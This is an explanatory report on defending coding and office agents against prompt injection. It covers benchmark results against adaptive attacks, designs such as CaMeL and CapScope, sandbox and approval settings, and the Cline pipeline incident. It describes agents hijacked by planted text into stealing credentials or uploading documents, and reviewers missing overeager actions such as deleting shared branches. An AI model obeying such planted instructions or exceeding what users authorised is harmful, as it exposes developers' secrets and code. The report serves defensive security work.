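Eight of the 12 were tested against planted instructions in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office tasks such as sending messages and booking travel. The rates below are for agents running Gemini 2.5 Pro, except the rate for MetaSecAlign, which is itself a model.

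| Defence | How it works | Tasks completed | Fixed attacks that succeeded | Adaptive attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 74.2% | 30% | 100% |
| Spotlighting | Marks untrusted text | 75.3% | 28% | 99% |
| Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | 73.2% | 21% | 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to resist | 73.2% | 5% | 96% |
| Protect AI | Filter | 39.2% | 15% | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | 72.2% | 26% | 94% |
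| PIGuard | Filter | 39.2% | 0% | 71% |
| Model Armor | Filter | 58.8% | 28% | 90% |
| MELON | Reruns the agent without the user's request and looks for the same tool calls | 57.7% | 0% | 89% |

MetaSecAlign's developers had reported a rate of 2% on this benchmark. The other four defences did no better. RPO and Circuit Breakers are meant to stop jailbreaks, but RPO failed against 96 to 98% of adaptive attacks and Circuit Breakers failed against all of them. StruQ, which trains a model to keep instructions and data apart, failed in every case tested. Data Sentinel uses a hidden key to check whether a text has changed the model's task. Its developers had reported that it missed almost no attacks, but Nasr and colleagues got past it every time.

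In the table, spotlighting barely reduced even the fixed attacks, and Nasr and colleagues conclude that defences of this kind add no robustness. Their results for GPT-5 Mini don't quite fit that conclusion, because adaptive attacks succeeded 75% of the time without a defence and 47% with spotlighting, and the agent completed slightly more tasks with it. The difference may be partly luck, since results varied a lot between runs of the attack, but spotlighting takes so little effort that even a doubtful benefit can justify it.

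The researchers also ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants and the automated attack tried the same 29 combinations of task, model and defence. The automated attack succeeded on 69% of them, and at least one participant succeeded on each. A defence that withstands automated testing may therefore fail against a determined person.

### What a filter is still worth

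Defenders reply that an imperfect filter can still be useful. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, point out that a filter forces the attacker to deceive two models. Nasr and colleagues agree that filters can stop unsophisticated attacks and call them a "useful—but limited" part of a defence.

Their results also give a rough estimate of how many more tries an attacker needs against each defence. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median successful attack took 13 tries without a defence, 21 with PromptGuard, 22 with Model Armor, 30 with Protect AI and 46 with PIGuard. These medians exclude attacks that never succeeded, so they understate PIGuard's effect. The roughly 30 extra tries that PIGuard adds may deter an attacker who has to post each one in a public issue tracker, but they hardly matter to one who can rehearse on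 their own copy of the agent, as TrojanBench did.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences against a weaker attacker, who sees only whether an attempt worked and gets six rounds of revision. In office tasks with GPT-4o-mini, attacks succeeded 52.4% of the time without a defence, 33.4% with DataFilter, 28.0% with PIGuard and 15.4% with Protect AI. The filters did prevent many attacks, but PIGuard had stopped every fixed attack, so testing it only on those greatly overstated its protection. PIGuard and Protect AI also reduced the number of tasks completed by a quarter to a half on every model.

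With PIGuard in place, attacks succeeded 17.3% of the time when the user's request specified the action and its details, but 54.2% when it left the choice of action to outside text, as in a request to do everything on a to-do list. With such an open-ended request, a planted order doesn't have to look like an instruction and can pass for ordinary data. Tenet's request to fix the outstanding errors in Sentry was also open-ended, since the agent had to find the remedy in the reports. A developer who names the fault and the files involved gives an attacker less influence over what the agent does.

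Few developers have tested filters on code against adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows how the defence works. *CodeSentinel* (2026) reports three such attacks on a filter built for code, one of which reduced the filter's F1 score from 0.82 to 0.74. The fall is modest, but an F1 score does not measure the share of attacks that get through, and the filter's own developers ran the test. Several of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had also passed their developers' tests.

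A check in ordinary code can do better when developers can specify exactly what it should look for. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports tests of nine set-ups in which an adaptive attacker tried to extract secrets from a model. Every set-up that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. When application code checked each response before delivery, no secret leaked in 15,000 attacks. A company can likewise search an agent's outgoing messages and commits for its own keys, but it can't write an equally simple search for sabotaged code.

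### CaMeL: planning before reading

Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) is designed on the assumption that planted text may deceive a model, so it limits what a deceived model can do. It builds on a two-model design that Willison proposed in 2023. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025), Willison explains how CaMeL turns a request into a small program. For example, a developer might ask an agent to summarise public issue 412 and post the summary as a reply.

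1. A privileged model receives the developer's request and the descriptions of the tools, but not the issue. It writes the plan as a program:

```
issue = read_issue(412)
summary = ask_quarantined_model("Summarise this issue", issue)
post_reply(412, summary)
```

2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the first line and stores the text under the name `issue`. It attaches labels that record where the text came from and who may read it. The privileged model never sees the text.
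3. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the issue and returns a summary. The interpreter gives the summary the same labels as the issue, because one came from the other.
4. Before the reply goes out, a policy checks the call. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe such policies as short functions that look at a tool call, its arguments and their labels, then allow or deny it. Here the number 412 came from the developer and the summary came from a public issue, so the policy allows the reply.

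If the issue contains an order to open a private repository and publish its contents, the quarantined model may try to follow it, but it can only return text. The program has no line that opens another repository, and nothing in the issue can add one. The attacker can still make the summary false or put a harmful link in it, and CaMeL will post the result, because the policy checks where data comes from and where it goes, not whether the text is true.

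The labels matter most when outside text supplies an argument to a tool call. If the developer had asked the agent to email the summary to the person named in the issue, the steps would still be fixed, but the attacker could choose the recipient. Willison's original design had this flaw. In CaMeL, the address carries the issue's label, so the policy can block the call or require the developer's approval. If a plan combines the issue with a private file, the result carries the file's restrictions, so the policy can also block the agent from posting it publicly.

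CaMeL applies a policy to a call only when the program reaches it, after earlier steps have already taken effect. An extension by Nikolaou and colleagues examines the whole plan before any tool runs. A company could use it to reject any plan that merges code without running the tests first.

### What CaMeL protects and what it costs

Maloyan and Namiot report that CaMeL completes 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with provable security. In Ma and colleagues' tests of ten defences, CaMeL was the most effective overall but caused the largest loss of usefulness on four of the five models. Progent and ROPE, two other defences that limit the agent's actions, reduced usefulness by at most 7 percentage points.

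CaMeL's users have to write and maintain its policies, as its developers acknowledge in a passage Willison quotes. If the policies are too strict, the system asks for approval so often that users end up agreeing to everything. One practical advantage, according to *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), is that CaMeL treats the model as a black box, so companies can use it with hosted models they cannot retrain.

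CaMeL's guarantee can fail when several agents work together, even if each one uses CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which one agent coordinated a database agent and a notification agent. They planted an instruction in the database and asked the system to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague. The coordinating agent put the summary into its request to the notification agent, which treated the whole request as trusted. The notification agent then planned an extra step and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

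When each agent uses CaMeL on its own, untrusted data from one agent can still end up in another agent's instructions. Sending instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels fixed this. On the benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used it on its own and 0.0% with the separate channels. The 0.2% still matters because an attacker who knows how the agents pass on text can target this weakness. A coding system would have the same weakness if one agent pasted a customer's bug report into another agent's instructions.

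Coding also conflicts with the idea of planning first. To fix the parser, the agent has to read an error before choosing which file to open, and see the test results before choosing what to edit. The plan can include branches for outcomes the model predicts, but developers often need an agent because nobody knows the cause of the bug yet. CaMeL is a better fit for the routine work around coding, such as sorting issues or drafting release notes.

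### Six patterns for safer agents

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues generalise the idea in six design patterns, all based on the principle that untrusted text must not be able to trigger a harmful action once an agent has read it. They think a general-purpose agent is unlikely to meet this standard with current models, so each pattern gives up some flexibility.

| Pattern | Restriction | What hostile text can still do |
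|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from fixed actions and never sees their results | Influence the choice, if it is in the user's own prompt |
| Plan, then execute | The model chooses all tool calls before reading outside text | Change the content passed to those calls |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Make the answer about its own document wrong |
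| Dual LLM | One model plans without seeing outside text, and another reads it without tools | Supply a false value, such as a wrong address |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program that handles the outside text | Change the data the program processes |
| Context minimisation | The system removes text, such as the user's prompt, once it is no longer needed | Influence the steps taken before its removal |

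CaMeL uses the code-then-execute pattern and adds labels and policies. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend combining several patterns because no single one is likely to cover every threat.

Three designs for a software engineering agent offer different degrees of protection against planted instructions. Asking the user to confirm sensitive actions still leaves many ways to hide an attack. For example, a deceived agent can add a harmful package to the code and wait for the developer to install it. Restricting the agent to trusted documentation and code is safer but rules out much ordinary work. In the safest design, a quarantined model reads outside code and documentation and gives the agent only a strictly formatted description of how to call the code, with limits such as 30 characters per function name. The agent then sees no examples or explanations, which are often what a programmer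 needs most.

A milder version could work for the customer's bug report. The quarantined model would fill in a form with the software version, an error code from a fixed list and the name of a function that already exists in the project, and the coding agent would receive only the form. This would leave almost no room for planted instructions, but the agent would lose any detail that does not fit the form. It would also still read test output and third-party packages, which can contain planted instructions too.

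### Fixing permissions instead of the plan

An agent that cannot plan its steps in advance may still be able to fix its permissions in advance. *Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) applies this idea in CapScope, a defence for coding agents. Before any agent opens a file, a model reads the developer's request and the names of the project's files and predicts which files and commands the task will need. The harness uses this prediction to set an upper limit on permissions, which nothing in the repository can raise.

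CapScope divides permissions among several agents. One runs the tests but cannot edit source code, and another edits the source. If the test output contains an instruction to replace a security key, the agent that reads it isn't permitted to make the change.

The researchers planted orders in five small Python projects and compared CapScope with three simpler arrangements, using 75 runs for each.

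| Permissions | Runs in which the attack succeeded | Runs in which the agents fixed the bug | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added limits | 47 | 72 | 145 s |
| A fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 | 70 | 140 s |
| One set of permissions for the task | 33 | 68 | 194 s |
| CapScope, with separate permissions for each agent | 3 | 68 | 316 s |

The list of forbidden actions barely helped, because the planted instructions were for ordinary changes inside the project. Under CapScope, the model still attempted the attacker's action in 34 of the 75 runs, so it was no better at ignoring planted instructions, but the harness blocked most of these attempts. Some of the extra time came from agents repeating requests that the harness had already rejected.

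All three successful attacks came through AGENTS.md, which the coordinating agent reads before it assigns work. Text in that file can influence which permissions, within the upper limit, the coordinating agent asks the harness to give another agent. This is another reason not to load a stranger's instruction files.

The result is promising but preliminary. Three successful attacks in 75 runs are compatible with a true rate of about 1% to 11%, and the researchers tested only one, fairly small model. The planted orders were also fixed, whereas an attacker who knew about CapScope would look for harmful actions that the permissions allow, such as adding a flaw to the file that the agent has to edit. CapScope also does not control what a permitted command does, so a poisoned test can still cause harm when the agent runs it.

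Researchers have already tested Progent, which also checks tool calls against permissions, with adaptive attacks. According to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), its developers reported attack success rates of roughly 0.5 to 4.2%. Ma and colleagues reached 7.7% in office tasks with GPT-4o-mini. Progent lets a model propose new permissions during the task, after the model has read outside text. CapScope avoids this weakness by fixing the upper limit on permissions at the start, but it fails when its initial prediction of the permissions needed is too narrow, as happened in two of its seven unsuccessful repairs.

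### Which defences to rely on

Instruction ranking, marking and filters lower the rate of successful attacks but do not eliminate them, so none of them justifies giving an agent access that would be unacceptable if a planted instruction succeeded. A model trained to rank instructions is the most useful of these measures, because it helps in every session and loses little ability. Marking is worth adding where it does not reduce the agent's performance. A filter is worth running if the company has measured its false alarm rate on its own repositories and finds that rate acceptable.

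A guarantee has to come from software outside the model, and it covers only what that software controls. CaMeL can guarantee that outside text adds no new steps to the plan and that data goes only where the policies allow, as long as the labels and policies are correct and no other agent treats the output as instructions. Fixed permissions can guarantee that an agent makes only the tool calls they allow, as long as every call is checked. Neither can guarantee that the code an agent writes in a permitted file is safe.

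## Limiting what the agent can reach on developers' machines

NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* warns that coding agents run command-line tools with the developer's own permissions. On a typical laptop, those permissions give an agent access to far more than it needs for a task such as fixing a parser: every repository the developer has copied, the keys for connecting to servers, the logins that cloud and database tools have saved, and often the company's internal network.

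Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise from February 2026 in which a researcher emailed an employee a ready-made prompt that looked like routine work. One step in the prompt was to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address, and Claude Code did so in 24 of 25 runs. Ranking instructions by source could not have helped, because these instructions came from the user. Anthropic concludes that only limits on the agent's environment work in this situation. Preventing the agent from either reading the credentials or reaching the address would have stopped the theft.

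### The settings OpenAI uses for its own staff

Codex's sandbox determines what a command can do, and its approval policy determines when Codex has to ask first. Wiesen explains in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that the operating system starts each command with reduced permissions, and that every program the command starts inherits them. A test script therefore can't escape the limits by launching another program.

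OpenAI (2026) published its own configuration in *Running Codex safely at OpenAI*. Some settings are in a requirements file, which staff cannot override, and the rest are in ordinary configuration or rule files.

| Setting | What it allows, blocks or refers for approval | In the requirements file? |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox mode | Allows read-only work or writing in approved folders; blocks running without a sandbox | Yes |
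| Web search | Allows results from OpenAI's stored index; blocks live pages | Yes |
| Network destinations | Allows Microsoft's login site and OpenAI's subdomains; blocks Pastebin, a public text-sharing site; refers unfamiliar domains for approval | Yes |
| Local connections | Allows connections to programs on the same machine | Yes |
| Writable folders | Allows writing anywhere in the developer's `development` folder | No |
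| Approval reviewer | Refers requests to leave the sandbox to a second model | No |
| Saved logins | Keeps them in the operating system's encrypted store | No |
| Account | Allows only ChatGPT logins to the company's own workspace | No |
| Command rules | Allow certain read-only commands to run outside the sandbox without approval | No |

The setting in the first row matters most, because it prevents a developer in a hurry from turning the sandbox off. OpenAI also uses managed settings on its Macs to keep a common baseline, so staff may not be able to change the settings in the last five rows. A company that copies the published files should check on a staff laptop whether staff can change those settings before relying on the files.

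### Writable folders and protected paths

By default, Codex can write to the current project and to temporary folders. OpenAI's setting extends this to the whole development folder, which avoids interruptions when a change spans several repositories. But an agent misled by content in one repository can then alter the others. Developers who also work on strangers' code should keep that code outside the development folder, or keep the narrower default.

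Both Codex and Claude Code restrict reading much less than writing. In its default mode, Codex can read files almost anywhere on the machine, and Claude Code's sandbox also allows reads. Limits on writing therefore protect the machine from damage but do little to keep secrets from the agent. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains why a sandbox needs limits on both files and the network. Without network limits, a deceived agent could send out the developer's keys, and without file limits, it could change the system to escape the sandbox and then reach the network.

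Some folders inside the project need protection too. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* lists three that Codex keeps read-only even when it may write to the rest of the project: `.git`, which holds the repository's history and Git settings, and `.codex` and `.agents`, which hold settings and instructions for agents. The documentation describes this protection for `.codex` and `.agents` only when they already exist, so a team can create them in advance.

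The Copilot flaw listed as CVE-2025-53773 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities shows why these folders matter. Planted text could turn off confirmation prompts because the setting that controlled them was in a project file that Copilot could edit without asking. An agent should therefore never be able to write to the files that determine its permissions.

A list of protected folders can still miss files that the agent is allowed to write and that programs outside the sandbox later use. *The Agent Stayed in the Sandbox. The Command Still Ran* (Miner, 2026) describes research published by Pillar Security in July, in which an agent stayed inside the sandbox but wrote a file that a trusted program outside it later ran. The redirected package installer in Codex was similar, because the harm came from a settings file that the agent was allowed to change. Any file an agent has written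 is untrusted input for every program that reads it, including the editor and the installer, and those programs run with the developer's full permissions.

### Network destinations

Commands in the Codex sandbox have no network access by default. If a company allows some, a proxy (a program that all outgoing traffic must pass through) can check each destination against the company's list of allowed and blocked destinations. A block always overrides a permission. OpenAI's documentation warns administrators against permitting every public site with a single wildcard, which would remove almost all of the list's restrictions.

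Codex normally blocks connections to the machine it runs on and to private networks, where databases and internal services often accept requests without a password. OpenAI's setting for its own staff lifts this restriction, a permissive choice that other companies may not want to copy. The documentation advises lifting it only when wider access is intended, and describes a narrower option of allowing a single local address.

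The first Codex sandbox for Windows limited network access but did not fully block it. Wiesen's team wanted to avoid asking for administrator rights, which Windows firewall rules generally require. They changed the settings that developer tools use, so that Git and package installers would try to connect through a dead address and fail. This stopped many ordinary tools, but any program that ignored the settings, as hostile code certainly would, could still open a connection. The final version creates two extra Windows accounts. Commands that should stay offline run under one of them, and the firewall blocks all outgoing traffic from that account. Setup now needs an administrator, but that seems worth accepting for a limit that still works when a program ignores the settings.

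Even an enforced network block leaves the agent able to do anything the permitted sites allow. Anthropic learned this from an outside researcher's report on Claude Cowork, its agent for general office work. Cowork has to reach Anthropic's own servers, so their address was on the permitted list. Instructions in a planted file led Claude to upload the user's documents to the attacker's Anthropic account, and the proxy allowed it because the address was permitted. In 2025, Anthropic had written that its sandbox for Claude Code would leave even a successful prompt injection "fully isolated". That claim now looks too strong for any sandbox with a permitted destination.

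Anthropic's fix was a second proxy that accepts only requests carrying the session's own login. Few companies will build one for every site they let agents reach, but they can at least check whether an outsider could have an account on each site and receive files through it. Outsiders can do this on code-hosting sites and public package registries, so an agent should use internal copies of them where possible.

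### Credentials

Encrypted storage protects the agent's own logins better than an ordinary file. Heaton (2026), in *The repo someone sent you can run code before you read it*, notes that Claude Code keeps its login tokens for tool servers in the system's encrypted Keychain on a Mac, but on Linux it keeps them in a plain text file that only the developer's account can open. A command that runs as the developer can therefore read the Linux file unless the sandbox blocks access to it.

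However, storage does not affect what a login can open. *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) reported in July that hidden instructions in Azure DevOps, Microsoft's service for hosting code and tracking work, could make coding agents fetch sensitive data with the developer's permissions. A sandbox on the laptop can't restrict those permissions, because the service controls what each login can read. As in the earlier GitHub case, the agent needs a login restricted to the project it is working on.

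Agents that run on a vendor's servers can do without some credentials. In Codex cloud, the container can reach the network during setup and use the company's secrets to install what the project needs. Codex then removes the secrets and starts the agent, which works offline unless the company has allowed internet access. If the agent reads a planted instruction, the configured secrets are no longer there to steal.

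The setup phase remains exposed, because the installation scripts of every outside package run while both the secrets and the network are available. Companies should pin and check package versions beforehand, and limit the setup phase's logins to downloading packages.

The agent in Claude Code's cloud version needs a Git credential throughout its work, but the real login stays with a proxy outside the sandbox. The agent has only a limited substitute. The proxy checks each request, for example to confirm that the agent is pushing to the branch chosen for the session, then attaches the real login and forwards the request to GitHub. A hijacked agent can still push bad code to that branch, but it cannot steal the real login and use it elsewhere.

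### Command rules

Some useful commands cannot run inside the sandbox because they need the network or the developer's logins. OpenAI's rules let the agent run a few of these outside the sandbox without approval. These commands view or list pull requests on GitHub, or read the status, description and logs of resources in Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. Other rules can block a command or require approval for it.

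These rules match only the beginning of a command, so their safety depends on everything that can follow. The two GitHub commands only display information. The Kubernetes rule is riskier, because `get` can retrieve stored passwords if the developer's account has access to them. Logs and pull requests can also contain planted instructions. A rule for read-only commands is therefore safest when the login those commands use cannot read anything sensitive.

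The rules users write are often far broader. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, found that a sizable minority of OpenAI staff had allowed every command beginning with `python`. Since a Python program can do almost anything the developer can, such a rule practically removes the sandbox. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands by June 2026, and many of these users had allowed interpreters such as Python or any command at all.

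Administrators can look for these rules in staff configurations and replace them with precise ones, such as a rule for the project's test command. Even that rule removes a lot of protection, because tests that run outside the sandbox can do anything the developer can. A better option is to change the sandbox so that the tests work inside it, for example by adding one scratch folder to the writable list.

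### Repository settings that ran before the trust prompt

These limits apply to commands the agent chooses to run, but the harness also runs commands of its own. On 2 September 2026, Manifold Security disclosed eight flaws, across seven command-line agents, that came from one such command. The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026) explains that a repository's own Git settings can name a helper program for finding changed files. When agents call Git in the background to check the current branch and what has changed, Git runs whatever program the settings name. That program runs outside the sandbox, with the developer's permissions and without an approval prompt.

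In Claude Code and Hermes Agent, the command ran before the developer had accepted the prompt asking whether to trust the folder. According to the advisory for goose, another of the agents, the command runs "before goose ever contacts the model", so a safer model would have made no difference. Codex's protection of the `.git` folder did not help either, because it only stops the agent from changing the settings, and a stranger can still supply them.

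An ordinary clone creates fresh Git settings, so the attack works only if the repository arrives as a set of files, for example in an archive or on a shared drive. This makes the attack easier to avoid, although Heaton points out that clients, contractors and job applicants often send code this way. By 9 September, nobody had reported a real attack.

OpenAI fixed the problem in Codex CLI 0.131.0, goose's developers fixed it in version 1.44.0, and Cursor also has a fix. Anthropic had closed one path in Claude Code by version 2.1.196, but Manifold found a second one still open in version 2.1.252 when it retested on 1 September. Hermes Agent, Qwen Code and Grok Build had no fix at that point.

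In November 2025, Anthropic changed Claude Code's start-up sequence so that Git would not run before the trust prompt, but Manifold found the old behaviour again in a version released in June 2026. A company therefore can't assume that an old flaw stays fixed after an update. Anthropic also lists three other reports, received between mid-2025 and January 2026, of code that ran before the user had agreed to anything. It concludes that a harness should treat a newly opened folder like a request from the internet and read none of its settings until the user has accepted the folder. Manifold's findings extend this to settings read by other programs that the harness calls, such as Git.

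Turning the Git feature off in each developer's global settings, as Heaton recommends, may not protect them, because a repository's own settings override the global ones and a hostile repository could turn the feature back on. Cloning from the original source avoids the problem. When that is impossible, a developer can check the folder's Git settings for anything that names a program before an agent opens it, or open the folder on a disposable machine without credentials.

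### How much human approval is worth

An approval prompt can let a command run outside the sandbox, so its value depends on how carefully people answer. When Wiesen joined the Codex team in September 2025, Codex had no sandbox for Windows. Users had to either approve nearly every command, including ones that only read files, or give the agent full access without prompts. Trębacz and colleagues describe how too many prompts lead people to switch to full access, write overly broad rules or approve commands they don't understand.

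Anthropic reported in May 2026 that users approved about 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and in August it reported that they approved 97%. Most of the commands were probably safe, so these figures alone do not show that users were careless. Better evidence comes from a controlled experiment in which 1,053 paid professional testers did coding work with Claude Code. In each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

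A classifier that judged the same commands blocked 937 (89%), including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, so 110 got past both. Requiring approval from the tester as well as the classifier would have raised the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The experiment probably understates how careful developers are with their own work, because the testers used a test environment and would not have lost any code or data by making a mistake. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, since it was about to make the classifier Claude Code's default. But the fall in refusals over a session is hard to explain by the test setting alone, and it is consistent with the approval rates from ordinary use.

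People seem to pay more attention when they have fewer, larger decisions to make. In ordinary use, they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections must concern style or scope rather than safety, but they show that people read the plans.

A sandbox reduces the number of permission prompts because most commands no longer need approval. Anthropic's sandbox for Claude Code cut them by 84%. A full virtual machine can also prevent any command from being exempted from the limits. Anthropic first ran all of Claude Cowork inside one, so no program outside it could grant an exemption. However, a company's security software could not monitor activity inside the virtual machine, and administrators could only collect its logs afterwards.

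### A second model as the approver

OpenAI and Anthropic now both offer a second model that answers approval requests in the user's place. OpenAI illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions by its internal agents. The sandbox allowed 9,280 of them without review. The second model reviewed the remaining 720, approved 713 and refused 7. After four of the refusals, the agent found a safer way to continue, so agents asked a person about only three of the 10,000 actions.

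The two designs differ in what the reviewer reads.

| | OpenAI's Auto-review | Anthropic's auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Actions reviewed | Requests to cross the sandbox boundary, and tool calls that need approval | Shell commands, web requests, outside tools and file changes outside the project |
| What the reviewer sees | User's messages, agent's messages, tool calls and their results | User's messages and tool calls only |
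| Overeager actions missed in tests | 9.7% of synthetic cases | 17% of 52 real cases |
| When the agent must stop | After 3 refusals in a row, or 10 in the last 50 reviews | After 3 refusals in a row, or 20 in a session |

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that its reviewer does not see tool results, because they may contain planted instructions, or the agent's own messages, because they might persuade it to make a bad decision. The drawback is that the reviewer can't tell where a detail came from. If the agent tries to cancel a job, for example, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a reviewer that does see tool results and can look up missing facts, but this access also exposes it to planted text.

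An overeager action, such as deleting shared branches when asked to tidy up, goes beyond what the user authorised. The miss rates in the table come from different tests, so they do not show which reviewer is better. Anthropic's rate is based on 52 cases, so the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as authorised by the user.

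Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a much worse result, which this weakness may explain. In a stress test of auto mode on 128 scenarios with deliberately unclear permissions, the classifier missed 81% of the risky actions. Many of the missed actions were file edits inside the project, which auto mode allows without review on the assumption that developers can undo them. That assumption fails when another system acts on the edited file before anybody looks at it.

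The evidence on planted instructions is similarly divided. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to make 720 attack attempts on each of several models, and none succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex's Auto-review mode, 5.83% succeeded. But the attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average against the latest Claude models without auto mode, so the test is evidence that the models are resistant but provides little evidence about the reviewer. The testers had also tuned the attacks to an older Claude model and did not adapt them to auto mode. Heaton mentions an independent researcher who later hijacked auto mode in about 60 to 80% of attempts. The gap between the two results resembles the one Nasr and colleagues found between fixed and adaptive attacks.

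OpenAI does not promise security either. Its own testers misled Auto-review into approving commands, and Auto-review does not check what an agent does inside the sandbox.

For routine requests, the second model is still the better choice. It makes mistakes, but fatigue does not affect it, and the realistic alternative is a developer who approves 97% of requests. A careful person is better for a few decisions, such as changes to production systems, deletion of shared data and permission for a new network destination. Anthropic also recommends human review for high-stakes production changes. The harness should refer all these decisions to a person every time, and the prompt should state what the command will change. If a developer sees more than a few such prompts a day, the administrator should adjust the sandbox before the developer's attention slips.

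## Running agents in automated build pipelines

A developer using an agent on a laptop can answer an approval prompt or stop the session, but nobody is watching when an agent runs in a build pipeline, the set of automated jobs that test, package and publish code. These jobs start when somebody pushes a commit or opens an issue, or at a set time each night. GitHub runs them through GitHub Actions, where a workflow file lists the jobs and the events that start them, and each job gets a temporary machine called a runner. Teams now add agents to these workflows to sort new issues, investigate failed tests and update documentation.

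*GitInject* (2026), a paper on prompt injection in build pipelines, describes the risk of giving an agent privileged access while it processes untrusted text. The agent has to read issues from anonymous users, pull requests from outside contributors and comments in third-party code. It also inherits the workflow's privileges, which can include a token for the repository, a command line on the runner, and the ability to post public comments or start further workflows. A single job can therefore meet all three of Willison's conditions for data theft. An attacker targeting an agent on a developer's laptop has to wait for the developer to assign a task that leads it to the planted text, but opening an issue may be enough to start an agent in a pipeline. If the first issue fails, the attacker can open another.

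Agents in build pipelines can often reach credentials. GitHub's *Under the hood*, published in March 2026, explains that everything in an Actions job normally shares one trust domain, so every process on the runner can read keys stored in environment variables or configuration files. This is convenient for scripts that do the same thing each time but dangerous with an agent. When Microsoft (2026) tested the GitHub Action for Claude Code, it found that the agent could read the workflow's Anthropic API key, and potentially other credentials, from the runner. Anthropic blocked access to the system files concerned in Claude Code 2.1.128. Microsoft had begun investigating after it noticed injection attempts in public repositories that used agents from several vendors. Some of those attempts may have come from other researchers, but a company with a public issue tracker should expect them.

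### How an issue-sorting agent exposed Cline's releases

Cline is an open-source coding agent that developers install as an editor extension or as a command-line program from npm, the public registry for JavaScript packages. On 21 December 2025, Cline's maintainers added a workflow in which Claude read each new GitHub issue and wrote a first response. According to Cline's *Postmortem* (2026), anyone with a GitHub account could start the workflow by opening an issue, and Claude could run shell commands.

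The issue-sorting workflow's GitHub permissions only let it read the repository and write to issues. But it shared a build cache, a store of files that jobs reuse to save time, with the nightly workflow that published Cline's test versions and held the publishing credentials. Somebody who controlled the issue-sorting workflow could tamper with files that the nightly workflow would later use.

In *Clinejection* (2026), the security researcher Adnan Khan describes reporting the problem on 1 January through GitHub's private reporting channel and by email, writing again on 8 January, messaging Cline's chief executive on 18 January and sending a last email on 7 February. Khan received only a ticket number in reply. Khan published the findings on 9 February, and within 30 minutes Cline had removed the workflow and begun replacing its credentials.

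Cline replaced its credentials for two extension marketplaces, the VS Code Marketplace and OpenVSX, but on npm it deleted the wrong token and left the exposed one active. Its staff checked npm's token page for the organisation, which showed no active tokens because it did not display the exposed one. On 10 February, an anonymous correspondent told Khan that they held working npm and OpenVSX credentials. Khan passed this on, and Cline replied the next day that it had revoked every earlier token.

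On 17 February at 3:26 a.m. Pacific time, someone used the surviving token to publish version 2.3.0 of the command-line program. Anyone who installed this version also got OpenClaw, an unrelated open-source agent. *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) reports that the security firm StepSecurity detected the release 14 minutes after publication. Cline published a clean version at 11:23 a.m. and marked the unauthorised one as deprecated at 11:30 a.m., about eight hours after its release.

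PointGuard AI's *Cline CLI Supply Chain Attack Installs OpenClaw* reports around 4,000 downloads of the release. According to the security firm Socket, the program normally had about 90,000 downloads a week, or about 4,300 every eight hours. Early detection therefore seems to have kept few people from installing the release. Automated systems also download packages, so the number of affected developers was probably lower.

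OSV's advisory, *Unauthorized npm publish of cline@2.3.0 with modified postinstall script* (2026), rates the incident's severity as "low". That rating fits the damage done, because OpenClaw is legitimate software and the intruder changed nothing else in the package. But it understates the risk, since npm would have accepted any other code published with that token, including code that stole every key on the developer's machine.

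### What the evidence says about the intruder's route

Khan demonstrated only the first step, using a copy of Cline's repository and Khan's own API key. Claude ran the planted command in every attempt. Khan worked out the later steps from Cline's workflow files. In a note quoted in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*, Khan denies any overt testing on Cline's own repository.

Cline has confirmed that the weakness could let an attacker reach the publishing credentials through a public issue, and that the intruder published version 2.3.0 with the token Cline had failed to revoke.

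The intruder probably obtained the token by this path, but this is an inference. Between 31 January and 3 February, the nightly job failed several times in a way characteristic of a testing tool Khan had released earlier. *Raptor Finds Root Cause of Cline’s Supply-Chain Compromise* reports that an investigation using an automated tool found an issue, opened on 28 January, whose title matched Khan's test text. Khan agrees with this account, saying in a statement quoted in *AI coding assistant Cline compromised, installs OpenClaw* that a different actor found the test in Khan's test repository and used it to attack Cline and obtain the credentials.

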